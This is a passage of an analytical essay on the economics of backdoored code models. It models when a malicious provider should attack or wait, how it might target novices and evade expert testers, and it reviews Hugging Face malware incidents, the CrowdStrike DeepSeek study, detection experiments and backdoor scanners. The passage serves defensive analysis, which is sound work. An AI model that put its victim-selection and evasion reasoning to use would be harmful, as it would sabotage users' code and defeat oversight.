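- persistence = the chance that the weakness will still be usable next period if the attacker leaves it alone now.

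In the notation used here, stealth is 1 − *x*. Let *P* be persistence, *s* the gain available this month and *V* the value of still having a usable poisoned model next month. Attacking now is worth *s* + δ(1 − *x*)*V*, and waiting is worth δ*PV*. The attacker should therefore attack when

*s* > δ(*P* − (1 − *x*))*V*

High persistence raises the threshold for attacking, so the attacker should wait for a better opportunity. High stealth lowers it, because an attack that nobody notices can be used again. If stealth is at least as high as persistence, the attacker should take every opportunity, however small.

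If persistence is 1, the right-hand side of this condition becomes δ*xV*. Adding the expected penalty *xF* and setting *V* to the value of honest business, *w*/(1 − δ), then gives the earlier threshold for a provider with honest income.

Suppose that a poisoned model usually offers a gain of 1 in a given month, but has a 10% chance of offering 20, perhaps because a valuable company has started using it. The provider learns the month's gain before deciding, has no honest income and faces no penalty. With δ = 0.95, the best plans are:

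| Stealth | Persistence | Best plan | Value of the model to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.95 | Wait for a gain of 20 | 14.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | Attack every month | 5.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Attack every month | 29.7 |

In the first row, attacking every month would be worth only 5.5, so patience more than doubles the value. In the second, the model is too likely to become useless for waiting to be worthwhile. In the third, the attacks are so hard to notice that the attacker has no reason to wait.

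Axelrod and Iliev applied their model to Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. They judged that it had good stealth but poor persistence. It relied on several unknown software flaws that somebody might have fixed at any time, so using it early made sense.

It is hard to judge how long a poisoned code assistant will persist. Developers keep the files they have downloaded, so removing a model from a hub doesn't remove it from their computers. But many developers switch when a better model comes out, and a new scanner might find the backdoor. If there is a 10% chance each month that the model becomes useless to the provider for reasons like these, a provider who can attack only once gains by waiting only while the potential gain is growing by more than 17% a month, compared with 5.3% if there were no such risk.

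A provider must also be able to control when the attack happens. This is easy if it serves the model from its own computers. If it publishes the weights, it has to plan ahead, for instance by using a future date as the trigger. ProjectDiscovery demonstrated another method, in which the harmful instructions are kept on the internet and an attacker can change them months after releasing the model. This makes waiting more valuable, because the attacker can choose the attack after learning who uses the model. But anyone who takes down the instructions or blocks access to them disables the attack.

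### Five malicious models among 3.27 million

In November 2026, someone published models containing inactive malware and activated it a few days later. On 26 November, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious models from two accounts, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by the following day (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*).

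The larger campaign came from an account called Mir2k, which created 14 repositories on 22 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). Twelve were empty and were named after models that people expected companies to release soon. The other two held models advertised as uncensored, with a Windows program hidden at the end of the file, in a part that the software that runs models never reads. The program could steal passwords, target cryptocurrency wallets and mine cryptocurrency on idle computers.

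At first nothing started the hidden program. On 26 November the owner changed the models' chat templates, small scripts that prepare each conversation before a model reads it. The new templates made the models begin every answer with a command that would unpack and run the program if the user copied it into Windows. The weights were unaltered, so this was a poisoned package rather than a model trained to do harm.

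There is little evidence that the owner delayed the attack deliberately, although the delay resembles the way Sobel's enemy builds trust. Four days is too short to earn much of a reputation. The owner also replaced the templates twice on the same day, and the second version looked for the hidden program in more places, so the attack may have been unfinished when the models went up. If the delay was deliberate, the owner may have started with a clean template to help the models pass early checks and collect downloads.

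If so, the plan had a drawback, because people who downloaded the models before 26 November received the hidden program but not the template that would start it. The owner could attack them only if they later downloaded the new version. A delay makes more sense when the backdoor is already in the files and can become active by itself.

The second account, timdedid, took a less patient approach. Its three models targeted coding agents that had permission to run commands. A phrase common in ordinary questions made the template insert a hidden instruction to download and run a script. Such a trigger produces many attacks quickly but also gives many people a chance to notice them. The repeated game predicts this choice for a provider with no income to protect, although carelessness could also explain it.

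Hugging Face had disabled all five models by 29 November, soon after they were armed, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*. The takedown limited the attack but did not end it, because a copy of one timdedid model was still available on Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it showed 173 downloads.

It is unclear whether the Mir2k campaign made any money. Its two models had 1,946 downloads, but Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and providers can fake popularity. Only people who used an armed version and followed its instruction were at risk. If 1% of the downloads had led to a victim worth $50, the owner would have made just under $1,000. That would easily cover a few hours of computing, but not the $2,100 in the earlier example that included 40 hours of work. The owner could spread the cost of writing the hidden program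 by reusing it in other campaigns.

Providers can also spread a campaign over many repositories. The Hacker News reported that, after the fake Privacy Filter of May 2026, researchers found six more repositories that used a similar program to install password-stealing malware. Each extra copy takes little effort and may survive when a hub removes another, so a large number of malicious models can come from a small number of people.

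Malspark's scan found five models in 3.27 million, or about one in 655,000, but it looked only for suspicious templates and for data hidden in the structure of model files, not for backdoors trained into the weights. Mada's five models, for example, had their backdoors in the weights and could have passed the scan with ordinary templates and no hidden data. The scan therefore does not measure how common such models are, and a developer who used that rate as the value of π would be treating models that nobody had tested for backdoors as safe.

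## Why would a provider attack only some users?

Each time a provider attacks one user of a poisoned model, it risks losing access to all the others. If that user notices the harmful code and reports it, the hub may remove the model and everyone else may stop using it. The provider then loses *V*, the value of the model's future use, so it may do better to give good code to anyone who might notice an attack.

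### The highest risk worth taking

Let *g* be the gain from a successful attack on one user, and *D* the chance that this user notices the harmful code. Suppose that a user who notices both stops the attack and exposes the model. The provider then gains *g* with probability 1 − *D* and loses *V* with probability *D*. Compared with giving the user good code, the attack has an expected payoff of

*g*(1 − *D*) − *D*·*V*

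This is positive when *D* is below

κ = *g*/(*g* + *V*)

Since (*g* + *V*)κ equals *g*, the expected payoff can also be written as

(*g* + *V*)(κ − *D*)

The second factor is the margin in Wu and Sang's formula, but κ now follows from the provider's gains and losses. This derivation is an illustration and is not in their paper. It supports reading κ as a cut-off rather than a probability of exposure. It also makes a separate survival time unnecessary, because *V* already includes the value of keeping the model in use.

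In the invented examples below, a novice has a 0.5% chance of noticing the harmful code and an expert has a 5% chance.

| Situation | *g* | *V* | κ | Payoff from attacking a novice | Payoff from attacking an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user, popular model | 1 | 99 | 1% | 0.5 | −4 |
| Valuable user, popular model | 50 | 99 | 34% | 49.3 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary user, model going out of use | 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.5 |

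In the first row, the provider should attack the novice and give the expert good code. In the second, the user might work at a bank, and the gain is large enough to justify attacking even an expert. In the third, the model has little future use to protect, so the provider can be less selective. The owner of a throwaway account can also be less selective, because an exposed model is easy to replace.

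*V* depends in turn on how the provider treats later users. Suppose half of these users are novices and half are experts, as in the first row. Attacking only the novices has an average payoff of 0.25 per user, so a model that would otherwise serve 396 more users is worth 99. If the provider attacked everyone, somebody would notice after about 36 users on average, and the model would be worth only about 32.

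Not everyone who notices harmful code will report it. If only one in ten reported it, the provider's expected loss from being noticed would fall from 99 to 9.9 and κ would rise to 9.2%. The provider would then gain from attacking the experts too.

### Guessing a user's skill

The provider can't observe *D*, so the model has to estimate the user's skill from the request. With the values in the first row, the provider loses eight times as much by attacking an expert as it gains by attacking a novice. Attacking an apparent novice is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that the user is a novice exceeds 8/9, or about 89%.

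It is hard to be that sure from one request. Park, Tark and Gong (2026) point out in *ExPerT* that experts may simplify a question to save time, while novices may use technical terms they don't fully understand. They collected 1,270 requests from 40 students, who rated their own expertise on each question from 1 to 5. The best earlier method they tested missed the student's rating by 1.16 levels on average. Because just over half of the requests came from self-rated novices, a method that always guessed "novice" would have missed by only about 0.95 levels.

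Their own method did much better, with an average error of 0.49 levels using the text alone and 0.40 when it also used typing rhythm. But it used ten earlier requests from the same student, each labelled with the student's own rating. A model downloaded from a hub would rarely have such labels or typing data. Self-rated expertise is also an imperfect guide to whether someone would notice harmful code.

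Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) studied about 25,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in *Speaking the Right Language*. They used another language model to rate each user's expertise and the level of expertise the assistant's replies seemed to assume. The replies assumed too much expertise in 57.4% of conversations and too little in 4.23%. Assuming too much is the less harmful mistake for an attacker, because it only means missing a victim. However, the assistant was designed to help users rather than estimate their skill, so these rates may not apply to a model trained to select victims.

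Wu and Sang's experiments largely avoided the problem because their trigger was an explicit statement about the user's programming ability, so the model didn't have to infer it from the style of the request. This trigger should produce few false matches, since experts have little reason to describe themselves as beginners, but it misses every novice who doesn't mention being one.

### The Nigerian scammer's solution

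Email scammers also want victims to identify themselves. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asks why so many scammers tell a story most people recognise as a scam. In one online collection of these emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% other West African countries.

Herley answers that sending the first email takes almost no effort, but each reply leads to a long correspondence. People who reply and later realise it is a scam waste the scammer's time. An absurd story puts them off at the start, so the few who do reply are more likely to send money. With a more believable email, the scammer would find more victims but earn less overall.

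In Herley's model, some users are viable, meaning that an attack on them would succeed, and the rest yield nothing. Attacking everyone is profitable only if

share of users who are viable > cost of an attack/(net gain + cost of an attack)

If 1% of users are viable, a successful attack must therefore gain 99 times what a wasted one loses. This is the same calculation that gives κ, with the loss from a wasted attack in place of *V*. The scammer can fail 99% of the time without losing overall because a failure wastes only a little effort. The provider in the first row of the table comes out behind if more than 1% of its attacks fail, because each failure loses 99 times what a success gains.

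Herley also shows how errors in choosing victims let many people escape. In one example, the attacker can tell a viable user from a non-viable one 90% of the time when shown one of each, and a success gains nine times the cost of a failure. If a tenth of users are viable, the attacker does best by attacking 81.8% of them and 18.2% of the others. If only a hundredth are viable, the attacker does best by attacking just 34% of them and 1.3% of the others. The tenfold drop in viable users therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of about 24.

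Suppose the provider can distinguish novices from experts equally well, and half of its users belong to each group. With *V* held at 99, the same method shows that the provider's best plan is to attack about 40% of novices and 2% of experts. Its average payoff per user is 0.06, compared with 0.25 for a provider that never makes a mistake. Most of the benefit of targeting disappears, and most novices receive good code.

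Herley describes a catch-22 for attackers who hope to improve with experience. When viable users are rare, attackers must be very accurate to make a profit, but they can't become accurate without first finding many viable users. A provider is worse off in one respect, because developers may stop using its model after the first failure. It could practise on paid volunteers or a throwaway model instead, but that would cost more than the computing alone.

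### What an expert's approval is worth

If a provider attacks only novices, experts who try the model will honestly report that its code is good. Their approval may then persuade novices to use it.

Suppose 2% of providers are malicious, and half of these attack everyone while the rest attack only novices. If many experts test a model thoroughly and find nothing wrong, they rule out a provider who attacks everyone, but not one who attacks only novices. A novice's risk of using a malicious provider's model therefore falls from 2% to about 1%, and further tests by people who present themselves as experts won't reduce it.

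Testers need to vary who the user appears to be. They could pose as a student, a shop owner and an experienced engineer, send the same tasks each time, and have an expert check all the answers for security flaws. They should also vary the apparent user's employer, country and project, since a provider might select victims by their value rather than their skill.

Such testers would also make attacks less profitable. Herley suggests adding plausible but worthless targets to waste attackers' effort, and attacking an expert posing as a novice would hurt the provider much more than attacking a worthless target. If these experts always noticed harmful code, then with *g* = 1 and *V* = 99, attacking apparent novices would stop being profitable once about one in 200 of them was a tester. The provider might respond by not attacking when a request looked like a test, so the testers' requests would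 have to resemble ordinary work.

### When targeting fails

Someone other than the person who asked for the code often reads it too. Suppose a novice has a 0.5% chance of noticing an attack, and a fifth of the novice's code goes to a senior colleague who would notice 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of them notices is then about 1.5%, which is above the 1% cut-off. The provider would lose by attacking this novice, even though it had judged the novice's skill correctly.

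Sharing code can raise the chance of detection much further. If a student posts an answer on a public forum and 100 people read it, each with a 0.1% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is 9.5%. Users might also compare answers to the same question and find that some of them had received worse code.

Targeting therefore works best against people who work alone and run code without showing it to anyone. An experienced programmer working alone on a valuable project may be a better target than a beginner at a large company. A model that judged users only by the skill shown in their requests would pick the beginner instead.

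### Less secure code for some groups

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a large test of whether code quality depends on who the code is for. The security company tested DeepSeek-R1 and models from other companies. DeepSeek-R1 is an openly available model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

The researchers combined 50 coding tasks they had written with 121 descriptions of the intended user, such as a financial institution based in Taiwan, that had no bearing on the tasks. They sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model rated the security of the code. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy when compared with a person's ratings of 85 answers.

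CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt didn't describe the user, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code. The model refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong.

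Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Lawfare), called the result concerning but suspected CrowdStrike of choosing particularly bad examples. CrowdStrike had given the rate for a control system in Tibet but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other contexts, and Uren assumed those rates were less alarming.

This suspicion is reasonable. Each description accounted for 250 answers, so the comparison is between about 48 vulnerable answers and 68. If the answers were independent, a difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so chance alone would produce about two increases of this size among the 120 descriptions. This doesn't explain the broader pattern that CrowdStrike reported for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but the company published no rates from which outsiders could judge how large that pattern was.

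The comparison also changes both the type of system and the place. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes an earlier Washington Post report on CrowdStrike's research, which gave a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems in general. If the tests are comparable, almost half of the increase from 19% to 27.2% came from the type of system rather than from Tibet.

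*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, tried to repeat the result with two of the politically sensitive descriptions and a control, and found no noticeable difference in several kinds of test. One test had only 100 answers per description, so it could easily have missed an eight-point increase. In another, the judge rated 85% of the code vulnerable even without a sensitive description, which left little room for an increase. The researchers also said that they had no background in security and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method.

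Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, show how such comparisons can mislead. They asked seven models, including DeepSeek-R1, for code with and without a description of an industry such as banking or nuclear power. Six produced code that could be analysed. Flaws appeared in 11.4% of programs written for a named industry and 14.0% of those written without one, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers left out two of the nine types of flaw. Some industry prompts had also changed the task itself. The study included no politically sensitive groups, so it doesn't contradict CrowdStrike's finding, but it shows why the tasks must stay the same when the apparent user changes.

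### Why the flaws don't reveal a motive

CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to determine the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. CrowdStrike suggested this could be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks.

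The Washington Post report listed two possible explanations besides deliberate sabotage. Training data about places such as Tibet might include worse code, or the model might, without being directed to, produce flawed code for groups it associates with rebellion. The highest rate of flawed code in that report, 42.1%, was for control systems run by the Islamic State. Governments around the world oppose that group, so a general association between hated groups and bad code seems to fit this result better than a plan to sabotage China's opponents.

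In *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), the American think tank FDD takes a more suspicious view, arguing that the flaws came from the model's biases rather than poor training data because they appeared only after the model had finished its written reasoning. CrowdStrike described a similar pattern for refusals, where the model planned an answer and then declined to give it, but did not describe one for flawed code. Even if political bias did cause the flaws, that would not show that anyone had planned them.

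Honest companies' models also write worse code in some contexts. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) tested models from several companies with requests that pressured them to favour usability over security. One kind of pressure had a 98.1% attack success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat, and the least effective kind succeeded more than half the time. An expert who found such flaws could mistake them for sabotage if they affected one group of users more than another.

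Suppose that 1% of providers are malicious, that 90% of their models write noticeably worse code for some group of users, and that 20% of honest providers' models do so by accident. Among 10,000 models, 90 malicious ones and 1,980 honest ones would show this pattern. Finding it in a model would therefore raise the probability that the provider is malicious from 1% to only about 4.3%.

DeepSeek-R1's results also don't look like a typical backdoor's. If the Tibet description were a trigger, the attack success rate would be 27.2% and the exposure rate 19%, whereas deliberately poisoned models have had success rates close to 100% and exposure rates close to zero. Frequent refusals would be a strange choice for an attacker who wanted to avoid attention. But a careful attacker might want a small increase in vulnerable code that looked like bias, since developers would be less likely to abandon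 a model over an apparent accident. That would lower the attacker's expected loss, which would raise κ and make more attacks worthwhile.

A test may not show whether a model's behaviour comes from its original developer or from a company that hosts or modifies it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but the answers from a version hosted by Amazon did not. A company that hosts or modifies a model can therefore change its behaviour, for better or worse. CrowdStrike avoided some of this uncertainty by testing the published weights directly.

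Stronger evidence of malice would connect the flaws to someone who benefits from them. For example, code that repeatedly sent passwords to a server controlled by the provider would be much harder to explain as bias than a missing login check that any criminal could exploit. Training records or messages between employees could also reveal a plan, but outsiders rarely see them.

A developer writing software for a Tibetan organisation can reasonably avoid a model that writes worse code for Tibet, whatever the cause. The cause matters more to other users, because an accidental bias gives them little reason to expect an attack, while a provider that deliberately sabotaged one group might attack others whenever the gain justified the risk.

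## How likely is anyone to notice?

Whether a provider gains from poisoning depends on two probabilities that the examples so far have assumed. *D* is the chance that a user notices harmful code in ordinary work, and *d* is the chance that a deliberate review catches it. In the inspection game with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, review can deter a provider only if *d* is above 20%. Researchers have measured similar probabilities for people and for software that scans models.

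### Thirty developers and a poisoned assistant

The most direct evidence on whether people notice poisoned code is from 2023, when code assistants were much weaker. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, recruited 30 professional developers from three companies. Each had to write three short programs to encrypt social security numbers, look up students in a database, and find the internet address behind a domain name. Ten developers used a poisoned assistant that wrote code from a description, ten used a poisoned assistant that completed code as they typed, and ten had no assistant. The researchers didn't tell the developers about the poisoning.

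The encryption task offered two chances to go wrong, so there were four flaws in all.

| Flaw | Used poisoned code from the generation tool | Used poisoned code from the completion tool | Wrote the flaw with no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 90% | 40% | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| Unsafe database query | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Unsafe system command | 70% | 30% | 20% |

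The developers given the generation tool used poisoned code in 33 of 40 possible cases. In three of the other seven, two developers took the tool's code and made it safer. The remaining four cases don't show that anyone noticed a problem. One developer accounted for three of them, and he avoided the tool's code because he wasn't sure that it worked. Another solved the system-command task without opening the tool. One of the two developers who made the code safer also tried to replace the fixed key, ran into errors, and accepted the poisoned version because time was short.

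Three catches out of 40 is 7.5%, well below the 20% threshold. But two people out of ten are too few to show whether the true rate is above or below it. These developers were also trying to finish a task for $12 rather than reviewing code for a real product.

The completion tool's lower rates don't show better detection either. Most developers in that group first searched the internet for an example, and the tool made no suggestions when they pasted in a complete piece of code. Those who retyped an example already knew what they wanted to write and often ignored the suggestions.

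The last column of the table may be the most useful to a malicious provider. Nine of the ten developers without a tool wrote the unsafe database query themselves, so they were unlikely to spot it in an assistant's code. The tenth developer reported avoiding it by accident while removing errors.

A developer may also fix a flaw, such as an unsafe query, without suspecting the provider. The provider then loses its gain but faces no penalty. If only one catch in ten led to the penalty of 40, the expected penalty per catch would be 4, and the threshold for *d* would rise from 20% to 10/(10 + 4), or 71%.

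### Looking for a flaw on purpose

Before the laboratory study, Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people, mostly computer science students, and quizzed them on which lines were vulnerable in two pieces of code. The results are closer to *d* because the participants knew there was something to find. Of the participants, 41.2% found the flaw in the code that handled a security key, 18.5% found the one in the encryption code, and only 8.4% found both.

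With the invented payoffs, reviewers like these could deter a provider from planting the first flaw but not the second. A single value of *d* hides this difference. Because the provider chooses the flaw, the relevant value is the one for the flaws that reviewers are worst at finding.

The same people would probably catch less at work than in the quiz, because a reviewer normally has to find one bad line among hundreds without knowing whether there is one.

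### Does expertise help?

Twelve of the 30 developers in the laboratory worked mainly in security, four in each group. Across both tools, the eight security experts who had an assistant used poisoned code in 20 of 32 cases (63%), compared with 26 of 48 (54%) for the twelve other developers who had one.

The tool mattered more than expertise. With the generation tool, the experts used poisoned code in 69% of cases, compared with 92% for the others. With the completion tool, the experts used it in 56% of cases, compared with 17% for the others, apparently because the others relied more on examples from the internet that happened to be secure. Years of programming experience made no statistically significant difference.

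Most of the experts knew about these kinds of flaw, but they said they had concentrated on making the programs work in the time available. *D* therefore seems to depend on a person's attention as well as their knowledge, and a model can't easily infer attention from a request. In this experiment, a poisoned assistant would have gained little by giving the experts safe code. But the flaws were subtle, and experts might be much better at noticing an openly destructive command.

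In the survey, self-reported expertise was a poor guide to skill. Its correlation with quiz scores was only 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who reported security experience trusted AI-written code more than those who didn't. The researchers suggest that the experienced group was confident of finding any problems.

### What reviewers say they check

Developers in 2026 know more about AI-written code and say they are wary of it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone reviews before they are added to a project. Each person answered the same questions about changes written by people and by AI, and 78.2% had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes.

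| What reviewers reported | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block a change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Pause if it is unclear who is responsible for the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Overall, 61.1% of respondents said they required more evidence for AI-written changes, and they were less willing to accept good test coverage as enough. This is sensible because code from poisoned models usually passes tests.

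But the survey described these habits without measuring what anyone caught. Even a strict policy of blocking changes that reviewers are unsure about won't stop a developer from approving an unsafe database query if they see nothing odd about it.

There are good reasons to doubt that developers who say they are cautious will detect poisoned code. In the 2023 survey, only 12.2% of respondents said they often trusted code from generation tools, while 50.8% said they often or always trusted completion tools. Yet the developers in the laboratory, who were different people, used far more poisoned code from the generation tool than from the completion tool. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision to some code. Telling them that AI had written it had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. They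 accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

Even skilled reviewers can't catch problems in code they don't read. Studies of public repositories, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, found that many changes written by AI agents receive no human review. Some projects may therefore fall below the 40% review rate needed for deterrence in the inspection game.

### When the agent runs the code first

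All of this assumes that a person sees the code before it does any damage, but an agent may write a command and run it within seconds. Minnich and colleagues warn that poisoned models and datasets can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer. A developer who reads the finished program that evening may be too late. If the agent ran a command without saving it in the project, the program won't contain it.

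If review in the inspection game comes after execution, a provider that is caught still keeps its gain of 10, so poisoning earns *g* − *r*·*d*·*F* on average. Full review then deters poisoning only if *d* is above *g*/*F*, which raises the threshold from 20% to 25%. If the penalty were smaller than the gain, no amount of review would deter the provider.

The developer's incentives change much more. Suppose discovering an attack late saves only 10 of the 100 the developer would otherwise lose, perhaps because there is still time to change some passwords. With a review cost of 1 and *d* = 0.5, review is worthwhile only if the probability of poisoning is at least 1/(0.5 × 10), or 20%, compared with 2% when review comes first. In equilibrium, the developer reviews half the time and ends up with *b* − 20 instead of *b* − 2, so with a benefit of 10, nobody should use the agent. Late review mostly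 protects the provider's other users, not the developer who does the review.

However, Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that the model only writes a request in a certain format, which the software around it may reject, authorise or carry out. A check at that point can stop a harmful command as effectively as a person reading it in advance. The value of *D* for an agent then depends largely on its harness and hardly at all on the user's skill.

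### Scanning the model

Three scanners from 2026 take different approaches to finding backdoors, and only one of them focuses on code.

The scanner that Microsoft announced in February relies on three signs of a backdoor. A trigger captures an unusual amount of the model's attention, almost regardless of what else the prompt contains. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoning data and can be made to repeat parts of it. A backdoor also often responds to incomplete or altered versions of its trigger, which makes the trigger easier to find. The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, looks for pieces that produce these signs, and ranks them as possible triggers.

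*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a method for detecting poisoned models without finding the trigger. A poisoned model, given the first fragment of the harmful code, often completes the rest. CodeScan therefore adds the same fragment to each of 20 harmless programming prompts, then repeats this with thousands of other fragments. If the answers to one fragment share a structure across unrelated prompts, another language model judges whether the shared code contains a security flaw.

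Tanveer's Neural Sentinel examines a model's weights for signs of tampering, searches for possible triggers, and studies how the model responds to them. It can compare a suspect model with a clean copy but doesn't need one.

| | Microsoft's scanner | CodeScan | Neural Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Model files | Ability to send prompts and read answers | Model files |
| Models tested | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 117 code models, up to 34 billion parameters | 22 model files |
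| Poisoned models detected | No figure in the announcement | All 84 in the main test | 4 of 5 |
| Clean models flagged as poisoned | "Low", with no figure | 7.4% on average | 0 of 17, but it cleared none of them |

Microsoft's scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Backdoors with varying outputs, such as insecure code, matter most for a code assistant. Microsoft says these are harder to reconstruct, but reports promising early results. The scanner also can't examine a model that runs only on the provider's computers.

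CodeScan's results are the best evidence that scanning can work for code. The main test used 84 poisoned models and 27 clean ones, each with about 7 billion parameters. Yan and colleagues had planted three kinds of flaw in Python code using four published attacks. CodeScan flagged every poisoned model, though its precision scores imply that in three of them it found code other than what the attack had planted. Scans took just under an hour on average. An earlier scanner designed for ordinary language did far worse, flagging 70% of the clean models. Ordinary code is repetitive, so a harmless list of the months can look like a planted response.

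Even so, if 1% of the models on a hub were poisoned, a false-alarm rate of 7.4% would mean that only about 12% of alarms were correct. The test included just 27 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could be quite different.

CodeScan finds only the kinds of flaw that its user names in advance. Yan and colleagues tried two more kinds with good results, but dozens of others are possible. A fixed, public list would give a *d* close to 1 for the flaws on it and close to 0 for the rest. Someone who can check only three kinds out of ten would do better to pick them at random for each model. A planted flaw would then have a 30% chance of being on the list, just enough to exceed the 20% threshold if the scanner is as reliable as it was in the test.

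The CodeScan tests assumed an outsider who controlled between 1% and 5% of the training data, not a malicious provider. Some tests included attackers who knew about CodeScan and adapted to it. When adapting made the harmful code harder to find, it also made the attack less reliable, so a scanner can reduce a provider's expected gain even when it fails to detect the poisoned model. CodeScan was built for models that complete code, and its main results do not cover agents that run commands.

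Neural Sentinel's error rates depend on whether a developer accepts the models it labels "suspicious". It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored", and the fifth and all 17 clean ones "suspicious". Accepting suspicious models therefore gives a detection rate of 80% with no false alarms, while rejecting them catches every backdoored model but also rules out every clean one. Tanveer concludes that the tool can help investigate a model but can't certify one as clean. He also developed it on these same 22 models, so it may do worse on new ones. The backdoors in his experiments produced short marker words or requests to use a tool, so it's unclear how well the method would detect a tendency to write insecure code.

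AI agents may also become useful for inspecting models. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how someone could turn a capable agent into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model. It reports that leading AI agents can identify such edits.

### Backdoors that no scan can find

Better scanners would raise *d*, but there may be a limit to how far. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed how to build backdoors that no practical scan of the model could find. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, summarise the two main results:

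- If a tester can only send inputs and see the outputs, no feasible amount of computing will find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.
- Even a tester who can read the whole model can't feasibly tell it apart from an honest one.

The construction uses digital signatures, which let software confirm who sent a message. The first result assumes that nobody can forge these signatures. The second covers only certain simple kinds of network and assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve some other mathematical problems, including one from lattice cryptography.

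A scanner would flag honest models and models with such a backdoor at practically the same rate. To catch 20% of the poisoned models, it would have to reject 20% of the honest ones too. Honest and malicious providers would face the same risk of rejection, so scanning would give providers no incentive to be honest.

These results are about searching a model for a backdoor before the backdoor has had any effect. The harmful code still has to appear eventually, and a person or program checking the model's output might recognise it.

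### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues therefore study a defender who sees the model at the moment of use, together with one particular input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger. They treat this as a game:

1. The attacker picks an honest function *f*, which answers yes or no to any input, and a distribution from which inputs come.
2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
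3. The attacker produces a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from *f* on at most a small share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with a probability of 50%, and has to say which.

The random draw in the second step makes defence possible. Suppose a function returns yes for one input and no for billions of others. The yes might be a backdoor, or it might be what the honest function was meant to return. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could pick two functions that differ on that input and are equally believable as the original, and the defender could only guess. But a trigger drawn at random after the attacker has fixed *f* is usually an unremarkable input, where a changed answer stands out.

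If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on ε and on how flexible the functions are, which is usually measured by their VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class of functions includes every possible combination of yes and no answers. The best defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to a maximum of 50%. Ignoring the constant factor, a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million give an error of about 0.1%. If ε is one in a thousand instead, the defender may do no better than guessing.

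The defender compares the model's answer to an input with the answer a more ordinary function would give. To predict that answer, the defender uses a small sample of the model's answers, then repeats the prediction with new samples. If most predictions disagree with the model's actual answer, the defender rejects the input. A provider wants its model to behave normally on almost every request, but in this game the trigger is easier to recognise when the model behaves abnormally on a smaller share of requests (a smaller ε).

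Real defenders have limited computing power, and the result then depends on the type of function. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are easy to defend when all inputs are equally likely. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must usually sit at the end of a long series of questions, so the defender can reject any input that requires unusually many questions.

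Suppose a tree has 1,000 possible endpoints and the backdoor changes at most one input in a trillion. The defender rejects any input that takes 20 or more questions. An endpoint that deep receives at most one input in 2^20 (about a million), so all 1,000 endpoints together cause false alarms on at most 0.1% of honest inputs. The defender misses a random trigger even less often. This check takes no longer than running the tree once.

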